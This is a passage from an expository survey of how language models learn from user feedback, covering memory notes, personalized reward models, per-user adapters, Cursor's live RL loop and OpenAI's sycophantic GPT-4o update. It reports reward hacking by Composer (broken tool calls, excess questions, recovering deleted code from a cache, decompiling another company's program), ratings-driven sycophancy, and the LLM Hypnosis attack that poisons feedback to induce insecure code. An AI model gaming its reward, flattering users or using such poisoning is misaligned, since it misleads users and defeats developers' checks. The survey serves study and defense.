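Liang, Kruk and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for using both kinds of feedback. Suppose a user's preferences change K times over T tasks, and a share γ of the tasks is ambiguous. If the agent can ask k questions about each ambiguous task, each with m equally informative answers, the expected number of mistakes is on the order of

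K + γT / mᵏ

With 1,000 tasks, 200 of them ambiguous, five changes of preference, and two questions with three possible answers each, this comes to 5 + 200/9, or about 27. The second term would be 200 if the agent asked no questions, and without corrections it could keep making the same mistake after each change. The calculation assumes that the user corrects the first mistake after every change and that one correction is enough. Several may be necessary, as Kate's exception for sleepy days shows.

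The experiments used simulated users with deliberately unusual tastes, 40 for household tasks and 20 for shopping. The table shows how often the agent succeeded on new tasks without further feedback, first after it learned a user's preferences and again after those preferences changed and it had a chance to adapt.

| Agent | Household, original preferences | Household, changed preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, changed preferences |
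|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

Corrections account for most of the final success rate. Adding questions raised it by only 0.5 to 3.4 points, although questions also prevented many mistakes early in learning. In the household tasks, the agent that could only ask questions did worse after the change than an agent with no memory. Its outdated notes made the requests look clear, so it rarely asked. The shopping tasks were hard by design, since a single unacceptable feature ruled out a product. Even after several passes through the training tasks with feedback, the best agent succeeded only 41.3 percent of the time with the original preferences.

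### Checking the result against the notes

A model can have the right note in its context and still not follow it. Users also often don't say what they want. *LiveAsset* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 331 messages from SWE-chat in which programmers corrected or clarified something, and found that 135 identified a problem without saying what the result should be. Its system therefore interprets each correction together with the results before and after it. The revised result, especially if the user accepts it, helps show what the user meant.

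LiveAsset stores three things for each lesson: an explanation of what the user wanted and why, a list of requirements that software can check, and relevant facts. In one example, a user writing a review of a hair styler objects to an invented claim about saving time. The system records that personal claims in reviews should reflect real experience, that the text should contain a placeholder when a time is unknown, and that this user hasn't timed the styler. When a later draft says "I save 10 min," a checking model finds the conflict and sends the draft back for revision before the user sees it. Revision stops when the checker finds no unmet requirements or when another attempt doesn't reduce their number.

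On π-Bench, a set of research and reporting tasks, GPT-6 Luna satisfied 92.5 percent of the requirements from earlier corrections when it used LiveAsset. It satisfied 80.1 percent with the full record of the earlier conversations in its context, 60.7 percent with the existing memory system Mem0, and 21.8 percent with no information from those conversations. The test mainly measures recall, because it repeats the original request after a simulated user has revealed the scoring criteria through its corrections.

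The advantage is less clear when the tasks change. On PAST-Bench, which covers office workflows, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.956 with LiveAsset and 0.933 with the full record. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored much higher with the full record (0.957) than with LiveAsset (0.866). Condensing a conversation into notes can evidently lose something useful, and current models can often find the relevant details in the original. However, including the original makes the prompt longer. In the CIPHER experiments, past drafts and edits used roughly three to five times as many tokens as descriptions.

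The final check also contributed less than the notes. On 20 of the π-Bench tasks, GPT-6 Luna's first attempt satisfied 90.2 percent of the requirements, and checking raised this to 93.3 percent. Most of the remaining failures were requirements the checker had missed.

### Whether people want the notes used

These results all come from simulated users who wanted the system to follow every recorded preference, which real people may not want. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people used their own ChatGPT accounts to compile profiles of themselves and lists of recent requests. They compared two answers to each of 15 requests, one written with nine relevant memories in the model's context and one written without them. When the model had ordinary instructions to use memories where appropriate, participants preferred the answer with memories 38.7 percent of the time and the one without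 41.9 percent of the time, and the rest were ties.

Telling the model to personalize whenever possible made results worse, and people preferred answers without memories by 49.3 to 34.6 percent. Telling it to use memories only if they would clearly help shifted the preference to answers with memories, by 43.3 to 40.6 percent. Preferences also varied by model. People preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memories by 48.1 to 36.5 percent, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without them by 59.5 to 30.7 percent.

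The researchers chose requests where memories substantially changed the answer, so these percentages don't apply to everyday use. The memories also included facts such as a person's job and recent events. Users may prefer a note that records a correction, such as "keep supplier emails short," to an unexpected mention of their profession. Still, a relevant memory clearly doesn't always improve an answer.

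### A reward model that reads a profile

A written profile can also guide a reward model. The system generates several responses to the manager's next request, the reward model scores each one with the profile in its context, and the system sends the highest-scoring one. A developer can instead use the scores for training, as RLHI does. Either way, someone has to write the profile, and a language model asked to summarize a user's conversations may describe their topics but omit the user's preferences.

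Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, train the summarizer to avoid this. Their method, PLUS, begins with past conversations and comparisons in which users chose between two responses. One model writes a summary, z, of a user's conversations. A reward model reads the summary and predicts the probability that this user prefers response A to response B:

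P(A preferred to B | z) = σ( r(A | z) − r(B | z) )

Here r is the score, and σ is the same function as in DPO. Without z, the formula makes the same prediction for every user, even when users disagree.

The summarizer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the user's actual choice. If the manager chose the formal email, a summary such as "often writes about late shipments" might leave that probability at 50 percent, for a reward of −0.69. "Prefers short, formal emails" might raise it to 90 percent, for a reward of −0.11. Training alternates between the two models. The summarizer learns to include whatever improves the reward model's predictions, and the reward model learns to use the latest summaries.

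Nam and colleagues compared PLUS with an ordinary reward model that ignores the user, with methods that represent each user as a vector, with summaries from an untrained model, and with the user's full list of past choices. PLUS improved accuracy by 11 to 77 percent over the ordinary reward model, but on constructed datasets. In one, half of the users prefer to talk about dogs and half about cats, so a model without user information is almost certain to fail. With new users and topics, PLUS was 25 percent better than the best earlier personalized reward model.

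PLUS was also trained on choices by 1,000 real people from PRISM, a collection of conversations with participants in 75 countries. When GPT-4o received the summaries PLUS produced, its responses won 72 percent of comparisons with its default responses. Text therefore has a practical advantage over vectors, since a company can give a summary to a model whose weights it can't change.

Gains in predicting real users' choices can be much smaller. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* describes a method that infers a persona from a user's past choices and adds informative examples from their conversations. The method improved an LLM judge's accuracy by 4.4 percent on Chatbot Arena, where people compare responses from different models.

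A reward model that can read personal information may also overvalue answers that use it. In the study with ChatGPT memories, participants with a clear preference chose the answer with memories 45.0 percent of the time. Skywork, a standard reward model, chose it 81.1 percent of the time when it could read the memories, and an LLM judge did so 67.2 percent of the time. Training on scores from either would produce a model that mentions the user's life more often than users want.

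*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* proposes learning from people's own judgments instead. Its reward model combines 12 features of the two answers and the retrieved memories. It correctly predicted 72.8 percent of clear preferences among people it hadn't been trained on, compared with 58.1 percent for the LLM judge. When some participants repeated the task three days later, they made the same choice in 73.9 percent of the cases where their first preference had been strong, so there may be little room for improvement. The two most influential features, number of headings and length, were unrelated to memory. People tended to prefer answers with more headings and longer answers.

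### Weights for one person

The third option is to train weights for a single user. Copying a whole language model for each person would be very expensive, so developers usually train an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The standard technique is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A large model stores most of its weights in matrices, and one matrix might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 weights. LoRA leaves this matrix, W, unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

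W′ = W + BA

If B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, together they contain 65,536 weights, 0.4 percent as many as the original matrix. Training changes only A and B. An adapter for two matrices of the original size in each of 32 layers has about 4.2 million weights and takes up 8.4 megabytes at two bytes per weight. When the manager sends another request, the server loads their adapter, and the model writes in the learned style without a note in the prompt.

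The main difficulty is that one person provides few examples. An adapter trained on four of the manager's emails might learn that every email concerns a late shipment. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization*, address this by starting every user's adapter from the same point, which they learn from other users' data, and penalizing movement away from it. The strength of the penalty is

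(1/K) × (1 + αH)

where K is the number of examples, H measures the model's uncertainty about them on a scale from 0 to 1, and α sets how much the uncertainty counts. With α at 1 and H at 0.5, the strength is 0.75 for two examples and 0.075 for 20, so the adapter can move further as evidence accumulates. On one benchmark, the method lost 47.9 percent less performance than the best competing method when the subject changed. Even so, Wang and colleagues keep the user's stable preferences in a written prompt, partly so that people can read them.

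A developer can also write a single preference into the weights. *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes edits that link a subject to a desired answer, such as "restaurants" to "peanut-free." Each edit includes several synonyms for both so that the preference applies to differently worded questions. An edit took 13.6 seconds with LoRA and as little as 0.2 seconds with a method that updates weights more selectively. After eight turns of unrelated conversation, the edited models still acknowledged the preference reliably, while models given it only in an earlier message did so less than 20 percent of the time.

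That comparison favors editing because Huang and colleagues didn't test retrieval. A product with a memory can retrieve the preference again for every request. The preferences were also synthetic, and no people judged the answers. General knowledge and reasoning scores barely changed, but the researchers measured this over only five edits. Hundreds of preferences in the same weights could interfere with one another.

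Personal weights make the most sense when the user can't easily describe what the model should learn, as with speech. *EvolveCaptions* (Wu and Jain, 2026) studied captions for 12 deaf or hard-of-hearing speakers. Standard speech recognition software often gets such speakers' words wrong. Each speaker read a script of about 600 words aloud while a hearing partner corrected the live captions. The speaker could approve or change the corrections. GPT-4 then wrote short sentences containing the corrected words, the speaker recorded them, and the system trained on the new recordings. For example, correcting "fok" to "fork" might lead to a recording of "She picked up the fork from the table."

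The system trained a complete copy of Whisper-base for each speaker instead of an adapter, which was practical because that speech model has only 74 million weights. Each update took less than a minute on one modest graphics processor. Over five readings with four updates in between, the median word error rate fell from 49.5 to 34.5 percent, and all 12 speakers ended with fewer errors than they started with. Speakers read the scripts in random order, and the improvement remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between the scripts.

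The captions still had errors in about a third of the words, and training took effort. Speakers recorded a median of 42.5 sentences, or about four and a half minutes of speech, and their partners made an average of 72.3 corrections or uncertainty marks per session. One speaker called the recording "kind of ... tiring." Some said they would do it for work meetings but were less interested in doing it for casual conversation. The readings were scripted, so the study doesn't show how well the captions would work in ordinary conversation.

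### Prompts and personal weights compared

Kirk and colleagues provide the best direct comparison between written profiles and learned weights. They invited back 530 PRISM participants two years after they had rated model responses, and had each talk to four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model. The second received a written description of the participant. The third had been fine-tuned with DPO on everyone's ratings. The fourth had the same kind of training but also learned a sequence of vectors for each participant, as long as ten tokens, which the system placed before the prompt.

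People preferred both fine-tuned models to the model with a written description, which also needed 38 times as many tokens when used. But the personal vectors added little to training on everyone's ratings, so most of the benefit came from learning what people in general like, as in the RLHI experiments. The fine-tuned models were also more sycophantic, so people may have partly rewarded behavior that wasn't good for them.

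Written profiles may still be useful despite this result. Some participants got a profile that GPT-4o had written from their ratings and conversations, while others got only a list of demographic facts, and the two worked about equally well. GPT-4o's profiles may have been poor, which is the problem PLUS tries to solve. The experiment also didn't combine a written profile with a fine-tuned model, which a company could easily do. General ratings of conversations also differ from a specific correction such as "no greeting," which a note can capture completely.

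The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the four models in roughly the same order as people did, but they predicted individual judgments far less accurately than people's own earlier choices did. This is a serious limitation for research on personal learning, which depends on individual judgments. The results for CIPHER, PAHF and LiveAsset are better evidence that the systems can store and apply a preference than that a particular person would be happier with the result.

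Participants also said they favored systems that ask for their preferences over systems that infer them from their chats. Written notes suit this best, because users can read and change them. But notes can be hard to delete completely. CIPHER and PAHF both merge notes, so information from one correction can survive in another entry after the original is gone. Personal weights have a similar problem, because deleting the manager's adapter doesn't remove the effect of the manager's data on a starting point or shared model that the developer trained for everyone.

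| | Written profile or memory | Reward model that reads a profile | Personal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | As little as one correction | Choices by many users for training, then each user's past conversations | One stated preference for an edit, or a set of examples or recordings |
| Cost per user | Extra model calls and a longer prompt | A summary, plus several candidate responses per request or further training | Training time, and storage for an adapter or a full copy |
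| Can the user read and correct it? | Yes | The profile, but not how the reward model applies it | No, only by giving new examples |
| Deletion | Delete the note and any merged copies | Delete the profile; the user's choices still affect the reward model | Delete the personal weights; effects on shared weights remain |
| New base model | The text carries over | The profile carries over; the reward model may need retraining | The developer has to train the weights again, so must keep the data |

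## Training one shared model on live user feedback

When a company trains its shared model on live feedback, a mistake can affect everyone who uses the next version, including people who never gave feedback, whereas a mistake in the purchasing manager's profile affects only that manager. Cursor, a code editor now called Grok Build, has published a detailed account of such training, and OpenAI has published one of a case that went wrong.

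### Cursor's five-hour loop

Besides suggesting code as people type, Cursor offers an agent called Composer that reads files, runs commands and edits code on request. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published in March 2026, Jackson and colleagues describe how the company trains it on users' reactions:

1. Cursor serves the current version of the model, called a checkpoint, to its users.
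2. Software in the editor records how they react to Composer's work, and Cursor's servers convert the reactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all of the model's weights to make well-rewarded behavior more likely.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to make sure it hasn't become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle starts again.

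Each cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can replace the model several times a day.

Most of Composer's training still happens in simulation. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model trains on coding tasks in environments that copy real Cursor sessions as closely as possible. A computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the user who gives instructions and judges the results is not. Another problem is that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in the two, as Cursor researcher Federico Cassano said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. Training on real use avoids both problems, but a user's reaction is only indirect evidence that the code is right, whereas simulated tasks often come with tests that the code passes or fails.

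The tests in step 4 are meant to stop bad updates. CursorBench uses tasks from Cursor engineers' sessions, with a median of 181 changed lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two public benchmarks, so it is fairly close to real work. But checking each version against the previous one can miss a slow decline. If each update lowered the score by 0.1 points, too little to distinguish from chance, updating every five hours for a week would lower it by more than three points. Comparing each new version with a fixed older one would reveal the decline.

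A benchmark built from a company's own work can also leak into training. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* discloses that an earlier copy of the company's codebase was accidentally included in the model's training data, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench.

### Why the data has to be fresh

Cursor's code-suggestion model, Tab, learns from a similar loop. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson and colleagues explain that it relies on a result called the policy gradient theorem:

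∇J = average of [ R(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s) ]

Here s is the situation, such as the user's code, a is what the model did, and R(s, a) is the reward for doing it. The right-hand side contains the direction that moves the weights to make action a more likely. Multiplying this direction by the reward keeps it the same when the reward is positive and reverses it when the reward is negative. Averaging the results over many actions gives the direction that raises J, the model's average reward.

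The formula holds only if the actions come from the model being trained. Once an update changes the weights, the stored actions are those of an earlier version of the model.

Suppose users disliked an assistant's chatty emails to suppliers, and an update cut their share from 90 percent to 20 percent. In the old log, 90 percent of the emails would still be chatty. Training on that log again would keep discouraging a habit the model has mostly lost, and its emails might become curt. The log would also contain few examples of any new fault the update introduced. Jackson and colleagues give a similar reason for keeping Composer's data fresh, which is that training on older data is more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps.

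For Tab, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step. Composer's users usually react within an hour of an edit. Their reactions are noisy even when fresh, so each update needs a large batch, which probably rules the method out for products with few users. The method may also become harder for Cursor to use, because the company expects agents to work for hours before anyone looks at the result. Feedback would then be rarer, but it should be clearer because users will be judging finished work.

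### What changed for users

Cursor evaluated the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions of a product. Edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and response time fell by 10.3 percent.

These results come from real users, but they are Cursor's own, and it gives no underlying rates, numbers of users or error margins. If the changes are relative, a 20 percent rate of dissatisfied messages would fall to about 19.4 percent. The faster responses may account for some of that drop. The first two measures are also probably close to what the training rewarded, so they are better evidence that the training raised its reward than that the code improved.

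The new Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28 percent larger share of them. The number of accepted suggestions therefore probably stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had mostly learned not to show suggestions that users would have rejected.

### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

A reward is only a measurement of good work, so training can raise it without improving the work. Developers call this reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues warn that the risk is greater in live training, because the model can exploit any flaw in how the company collects reactions or converts them into rewards.

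The first case involved tool calls, the commands Composer writes to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data, so an invalid call could never earn a negative reward. Suppose a completed task earns 1, a failed one earns −1, and Composer has a 20 percent chance of completing a task. Attempting the task is then worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while an invalid call is worth 0.

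Broken calls can become more common under this rule even though nothing rewards them directly. Training makes real attempts at hard tasks less likely, and because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, some of the lost probability goes to broken calls. Composer ended up making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples, but it doesn't explain how it noticed them.

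The second case involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so a bad edit could lower it, but a question contained no code to penalize. Asking first is good behavior when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function never penalized asking too many questions, so Composer asked more and edited less. Cursor's developers noticed the falling edit rate through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilize the rate.

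Tab's reward creates a similar incentive by design, since showing nothing scores zero and a rejected suggestion scores below zero. That suits a feature that interrupts people as they type, but not an agent that someone has asked to fix a bug.

### Whether users expose the cheating

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is also harder to get away with in live training. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their work done and are less forgiving, so their reactions to each attempted hack alert developers to the problem.

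This is true of faults that users notice and react to. A programmer would soon notice an agent that kept failing to open files. But Cursor says it discovered the needless questions through monitoring. A single question can seem reasonable to the user, and the excess becomes obvious only across thousands of sessions.

The argument also assumes that the reward "truly captures what users want." GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a measure that didn't. GitHub originally optimized Copilot for the share of suggestions that users accepted, and found that this could favor large numbers of short, simple ones. It learned of the problem from what users told it, not from the acceptance data, which recorded each accepted short suggestion as a success. GitHub now also optimizes for the number of accepted characters that stay in the code.

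*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a model to write messages that were more likely to receive a "Love" reaction. The researchers randomly assigned real users of a chat product to the original model, a moderately optimized one or an aggressively optimized one. Users left more Love reactions when training gave more weight to predicted reactions, but the model got worse in one respect as the reward rose. The largest increases in Love reactions came in role-playing, relationship support and companionship.

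The aggressively optimized model also began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people react warmly to a goodbye. This problem was not apparent from the number of Love reactions. The researchers also examined the responses by hand, which is a better way to find such problems.

Some shortcuts give users nothing to object to. Composer 2.5 trained on simulated tasks in which it had to rebuild a feature removed from a program. In one case, it recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct an outside company's interface. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that automated monitoring tools found these cases. No users were involved, so the cases don't contradict the argument about live training, but a user who received working code would have had little reason to complain about how the model produced it.

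### When users liked the fault

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that its responses pleased users at the expense of truth or the users' own interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the responses went beyond flattery and also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

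OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favor agreeable answers. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

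The invented scores below show how this can happen. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model can either criticize or praise it.

| Response | Primary reward | Reward from ratings | Total, with 10% weight on ratings | Total, with 40% weight on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Flattery | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The primary reward prefers the criticism in both cases. Once the ratings have enough weight, though, training makes the flattery more likely.

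Ratings may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. It called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

Several checks before the release missed the problem. Automated tests of skills and behavior generally looked good, and the safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI had researchers working on related issues, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it, and OpenAI sided with the users.

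The A/B test was poorly suited to settling the disagreement because it measured success partly by thumbs ratings, which the update had just trained the model to earn. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would probably do well.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised several changes:

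- Problems with personality, reliability or deception can block a release, even if the A/B tests look good.
- The tests before each release include sycophancy.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
- Some updates go to volunteers first.

OpenAI did not promise to stop training on ratings. In its first statement, quoted in the post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on its community forum, the company described thumbs ratings as part of how it teaches its models and blamed the failure on too much focus on short-term feedback. A rating that someone gives right after reading advice can't reflect how the advice turned out. Both statements date from 2025, so they don't show how much ratings contribute to training OpenAI's current models, if at all.

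### How a few users can shift the shared model

In the GPT-4o episode, the ratings came from ordinary users. A small group, or even one persistent person, could also try to push a shared model in a direction they chose. A few hundred malicious ratings could have an effect even among millions of sincere ones, because most sincere ratings concern other subjects. For example, if 200 ratings all support a false claim about one supplier, a million ratings of recipes and cover letters provide no evidence against it.

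In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested such an attack on two open models with about 7 billion parameters each. Like an ordinary user, the simulated attacker could write requests and rate responses but couldn't write the responses or edit the training data. In the main experiments, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were malicious, and the rest came from a public preference dataset. The researchers did not attack any production system, and they contacted major developers about the weakness.

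The table shows results for the main model, Zephyr-7B, after training on individual positive and negative ratings. In the multiple-choice test, the model chose between a good answer and the one the attacker wanted.

| What the attacker promoted | Chosen in the multiple-choice test | Produced in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| False facts about invented things | 51–65% (5% before training) | Hardly ever |
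| False financial news | 81% (34% before training) | Hardly ever |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The model's scores on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning barely changed. The number of malicious examples mattered more than their share. When the researchers mixed 100 of them with 10,000 ordinary examples, the model still chose the false news 73 percent of the time. Hillel and colleagues suspect that the malicious examples all shift the weights in the same direction, while the ordinary ones do little to reverse that shift.

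The multiple-choice results make the attack look more effective than it was. A model that only came to rate two answers as equally likely would choose the false one about half the time. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, the false facts and news hardly ever appeared. In a preliminary experiment where half of the 10,000 examples were malicious, only 16 percent of the answers contained false content.

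The insecure code result is more worrying because it appeared when the model was writing freely. The code skipped a standard check of a website's identity. The model could presumably write such code already, so the ratings only had to make it more common. Many programmers wouldn't notice the missing check, since the program runs without it.

The effect also depends on the training method. When Hillel and colleagues repeated the experiment on false facts with DPO, they reported an effect of 11 percent on the multiple-choice test and 5 percent in open-ended answers. This looks much weaker than the main result, though they describe the two as comparable. It's unclear how well these results apply to much larger commercial models, whose developers may already screen user feedback.

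### Defenses against malicious feedback

A developer could limit how many ratings from each account enter training. With a limit of five, an attacker who needed 200 examples would need 40 accounts. That would stop one annoyed user but probably not an organized group. Sun, Du and colleagues (2024), in *FDI*, note that attackers can create automated accounts for this purpose, so a limit's effectiveness depends on how well the company detects them. The limit should also be a fixed number, because one that grew with the total amount of feedback would let each attacker add more ratings to the training data of a larger product. Hillel and colleagues tested no defenses, so this case for limits is inferred from their attack results.

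There is more evidence on filtering feedback, and much of it is discouraging. Some developers of coding models discard feedback that contains syntax errors, and a research system called Jigsaw ignores corrections that change the model's output too much. Harmful code can pass both filters if it is syntactically valid and changes the output only slightly. Sun and colleagues rebuilt two kinds of coding assistant, one that retrieved earlier feedback as examples and one that continually trained on it. Malicious feedback made both produce harmful code and unwanted advertising, and the existing defenses the researchers examined were ineffective.

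Filtering can work when the developer knows what to look for. Peng and colleagues avoided a bias against refusals in their reward model by correcting a few hundred labels from users who had complained about justified refusals. Those complaints follow a recognizable pattern, but a made-up news story does not, so a filter would have to check it against the facts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' filter does not do this.

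Testing the model before release is another defense, but Hillel and colleagues' results show that general benchmarks aren't enough. Security tests would probably catch a model that writes insecure code in 60 percent of its answers, but an obscure false claim is much harder to catch because testers wouldn't think to ask about it.

A developer could also require many unrelated users to support a lesson before it reaches the shared model. This would make small attacks harder, but it would also discard rare corrections that are right. It wouldn't prevent another GPT-4o episode, because many users can sincerely prefer agreeable answers.

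### What developers disclose about feedback

Most other uses of feedback that developers describe are less direct than Cursor's loop. GitHub trains the model behind Copilot's next-edit suggestions with reinforcement learning, using an automated grader to judge each proposed edit. This lets GitHub train on code that has no user labels, and it teaches the model what makes an edit good or bad.

Cognition, another maker of coding agents, adjusted the reward for its bug-checking agent, SWE-check, based on how in-house testers used it. One measure was how long they took to switch away from the agent after starting it. In-house testers can explain what bothers them, but they may not resemble customers.

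Cursor also uses feedback to choose training tasks for its models. A 2026 conference talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026) described an outer loop in which user feedback and usage measurements help developers create evaluations and harder training tasks. An inner loop then trains the model on those tasks. Users' reactions influence the choice of tasks here but aren't used to score each answer, so a misleading reaction can affect the model only if a developer doesn't catch it.

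For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor added a method that closely resembles SDPO but replaces the user's next message with a short hint, inserted where the model made a mistake. For example, if the model called a tool that doesn't exist, the hint might list the available tools. Cursor constructs the hints itself, which avoids the risk of a false complaint from a user but requires Cursor to know what the model did wrong.

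Models can learn from user data without a reward. Cursor disclosed in July 2026 that Grok 4.5, which it trained with SpaceXAI, learned from trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including developers' interactions with agents. A model can learn from such data how people respond to an agent's mistakes, even if nobody labels the responses as good or bad. *Introducing Grok 4.7*, Cursor's announcement of a later model, emphasizes a larger base model and longer reinforcement learning on problems that take hours, and doesn't mention live feedback. It's unclear from these announcements whether Cursor still uses its five-hour loop.

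In *Improving Large Language Model Responses Using Implicit Feedback from Conversational Refinement Metrics*, Chugh, Mone and colleagues (2025) propose classifying follow-up messages, with users' permission, as either attempts to fix a response or signs that it met the user's goal. Reinforcement learning would then make responses that needed fixing less likely. They name no company that does this, so the proposal isn't evidence of current practice.

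Training on logs is more complicated when a product offers several companies' models, because the logs contain text that competitors' models wrote. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, and OpenAI announced soon afterwards that it would stop supplying models to Cursor. In December it agreed to continue. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the new agreement includes stronger protections over how OpenAI's models and their outputs can be used. Constantin doesn't say whether those protections cover training on users' corrections to OpenAI's responses.

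## When personal learning entrenches the wrong preference

When a system learns something wrong about one purchasing manager, the error is harder to notice than GPT-4o's flattery was, because it appears only in that manager's conversations and the manager may not recognize it. Recording every correction accurately doesn't prevent such errors, because a correction shows only what someone wanted at one moment. The system still has to work out how long the preference will last, where it applies, whether it rests on a mistake, and whether to act on it.

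### Four errors

If the manager writes, "Two lines at most, I'm about to board," and the assistant saves the note "prefers two-line emails," it has stored a one-time request as a lasting preference. Models that write their own notes are prone to this because a short note leaves out the circumstances. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a scripted user make a claim in a short chat with each of 16 models, then ask questions in a new chat where the model had only its own notes. In 38.8 percent of runs, the model recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by turning an opinion into part of the user's biography. In 25 percent, the note didn't show that the claim came from the user.

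A system can also apply a preference everywhere when it fits only some situations. The manager wants three formal sentences about a late shipment, but not in a condolence letter to a colleague. Some of these errors are harder to spot because the connection sounds thoughtful. In an example from *PersEvalBench* (2026), a user who refuses to see tribute acts needs a restaurant for their parents' anniversary, and the assistant recommends "the original" restaurant, citing the user's rule about concerts. Models seem better at recognizing that a preference doesn't apply than at leaving it out. In *PairPref* (2026), which uses 1,227 pairs of situations, models often selected the appropriate replies but applied the preference in both situations when they wrote their own.

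A system sometimes stores a user's false belief as a preference. In one of Mao and colleagues' tasks, a user who runs an organizing business insists that people should never throw things away and should catalog everything they own, a method the user calls Sentimental Archiving. The agent saves this as the user's preferred method. When the user later asks for a guide for new clients, the agent tells them to catalog every item, although professional organizers advise sorting and discarding. Unlike a taste for formal emails, a claim about how to clear a room can be false, but storing it as a preference means that nobody checks it.

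The last error is learning a preference that harms the user or someone else. A person who is trying to stay off drugs might tell the assistant that they want to use again and ask for encouragement. The assistant may have understood this preference perfectly, and it may last for months. Letting a preference expire, applying it more narrowly or checking it against the facts would help with the earlier errors, but not with this one.

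### How the log comes to agree with the profile

Personal learning can make these errors hard to undo because it changes the evidence that the system later learns from. Suppose the manager wants short emails 60 percent of the time and fuller ones 40 percent of the time, but the assistant has concluded that short is always right. Its next 100 drafts are all short, and 40 of them are too short. The manager is busy and fixes only 10 of those 40. The log then contains 90 accepted drafts and 10 corrections, so the manager appears to want short emails 90 percent of the time. The log also contains no fuller drafts that the manager might have liked better.

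Some systems strengthen this effect by design. Whenever a user barely edits a draft, CIPHER stores another copy of the preference description it used for that draft, alongside the new request. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) describes a related failure called personalization fatigue, in which a system keeps reinforcing a preference it has already used enough. The benchmark tests whether a chatbot stops steering every answer back to the same preference after using it several times.

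The user's preferences may change as well. People who had edited an AI-written paragraph preferred it to their own 63 percent of the time, as noted earlier, and someone who sends only short emails for a year may come to like them. The profile would then be accurate, but partly because the assistant had changed what the user likes.

A system that learns quickly can also unlearn quickly, as SDPO did when a simulated user reversed its preferences. However, that user reacted to every response, and a wrong preference becomes entrenched when people don't. A more practical remedy is to occasionally offer a different kind of draft. The user would see a few unwanted emails, but the log would then contain different kinds of drafts to compare.

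### What users approve of

Users' ratings can't be relied on to break the loop, because users don't dislike everything that is bad for them. The best evidence for this from real people is in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used language models to analyze about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The study looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that they could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. It also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The table combines the paper's findings with the rates in Anthropic's summary of the study.

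| What the conversation could distort | Severe cases | Approval when the potential was moderate or severe | Approval when the distortion seemed to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
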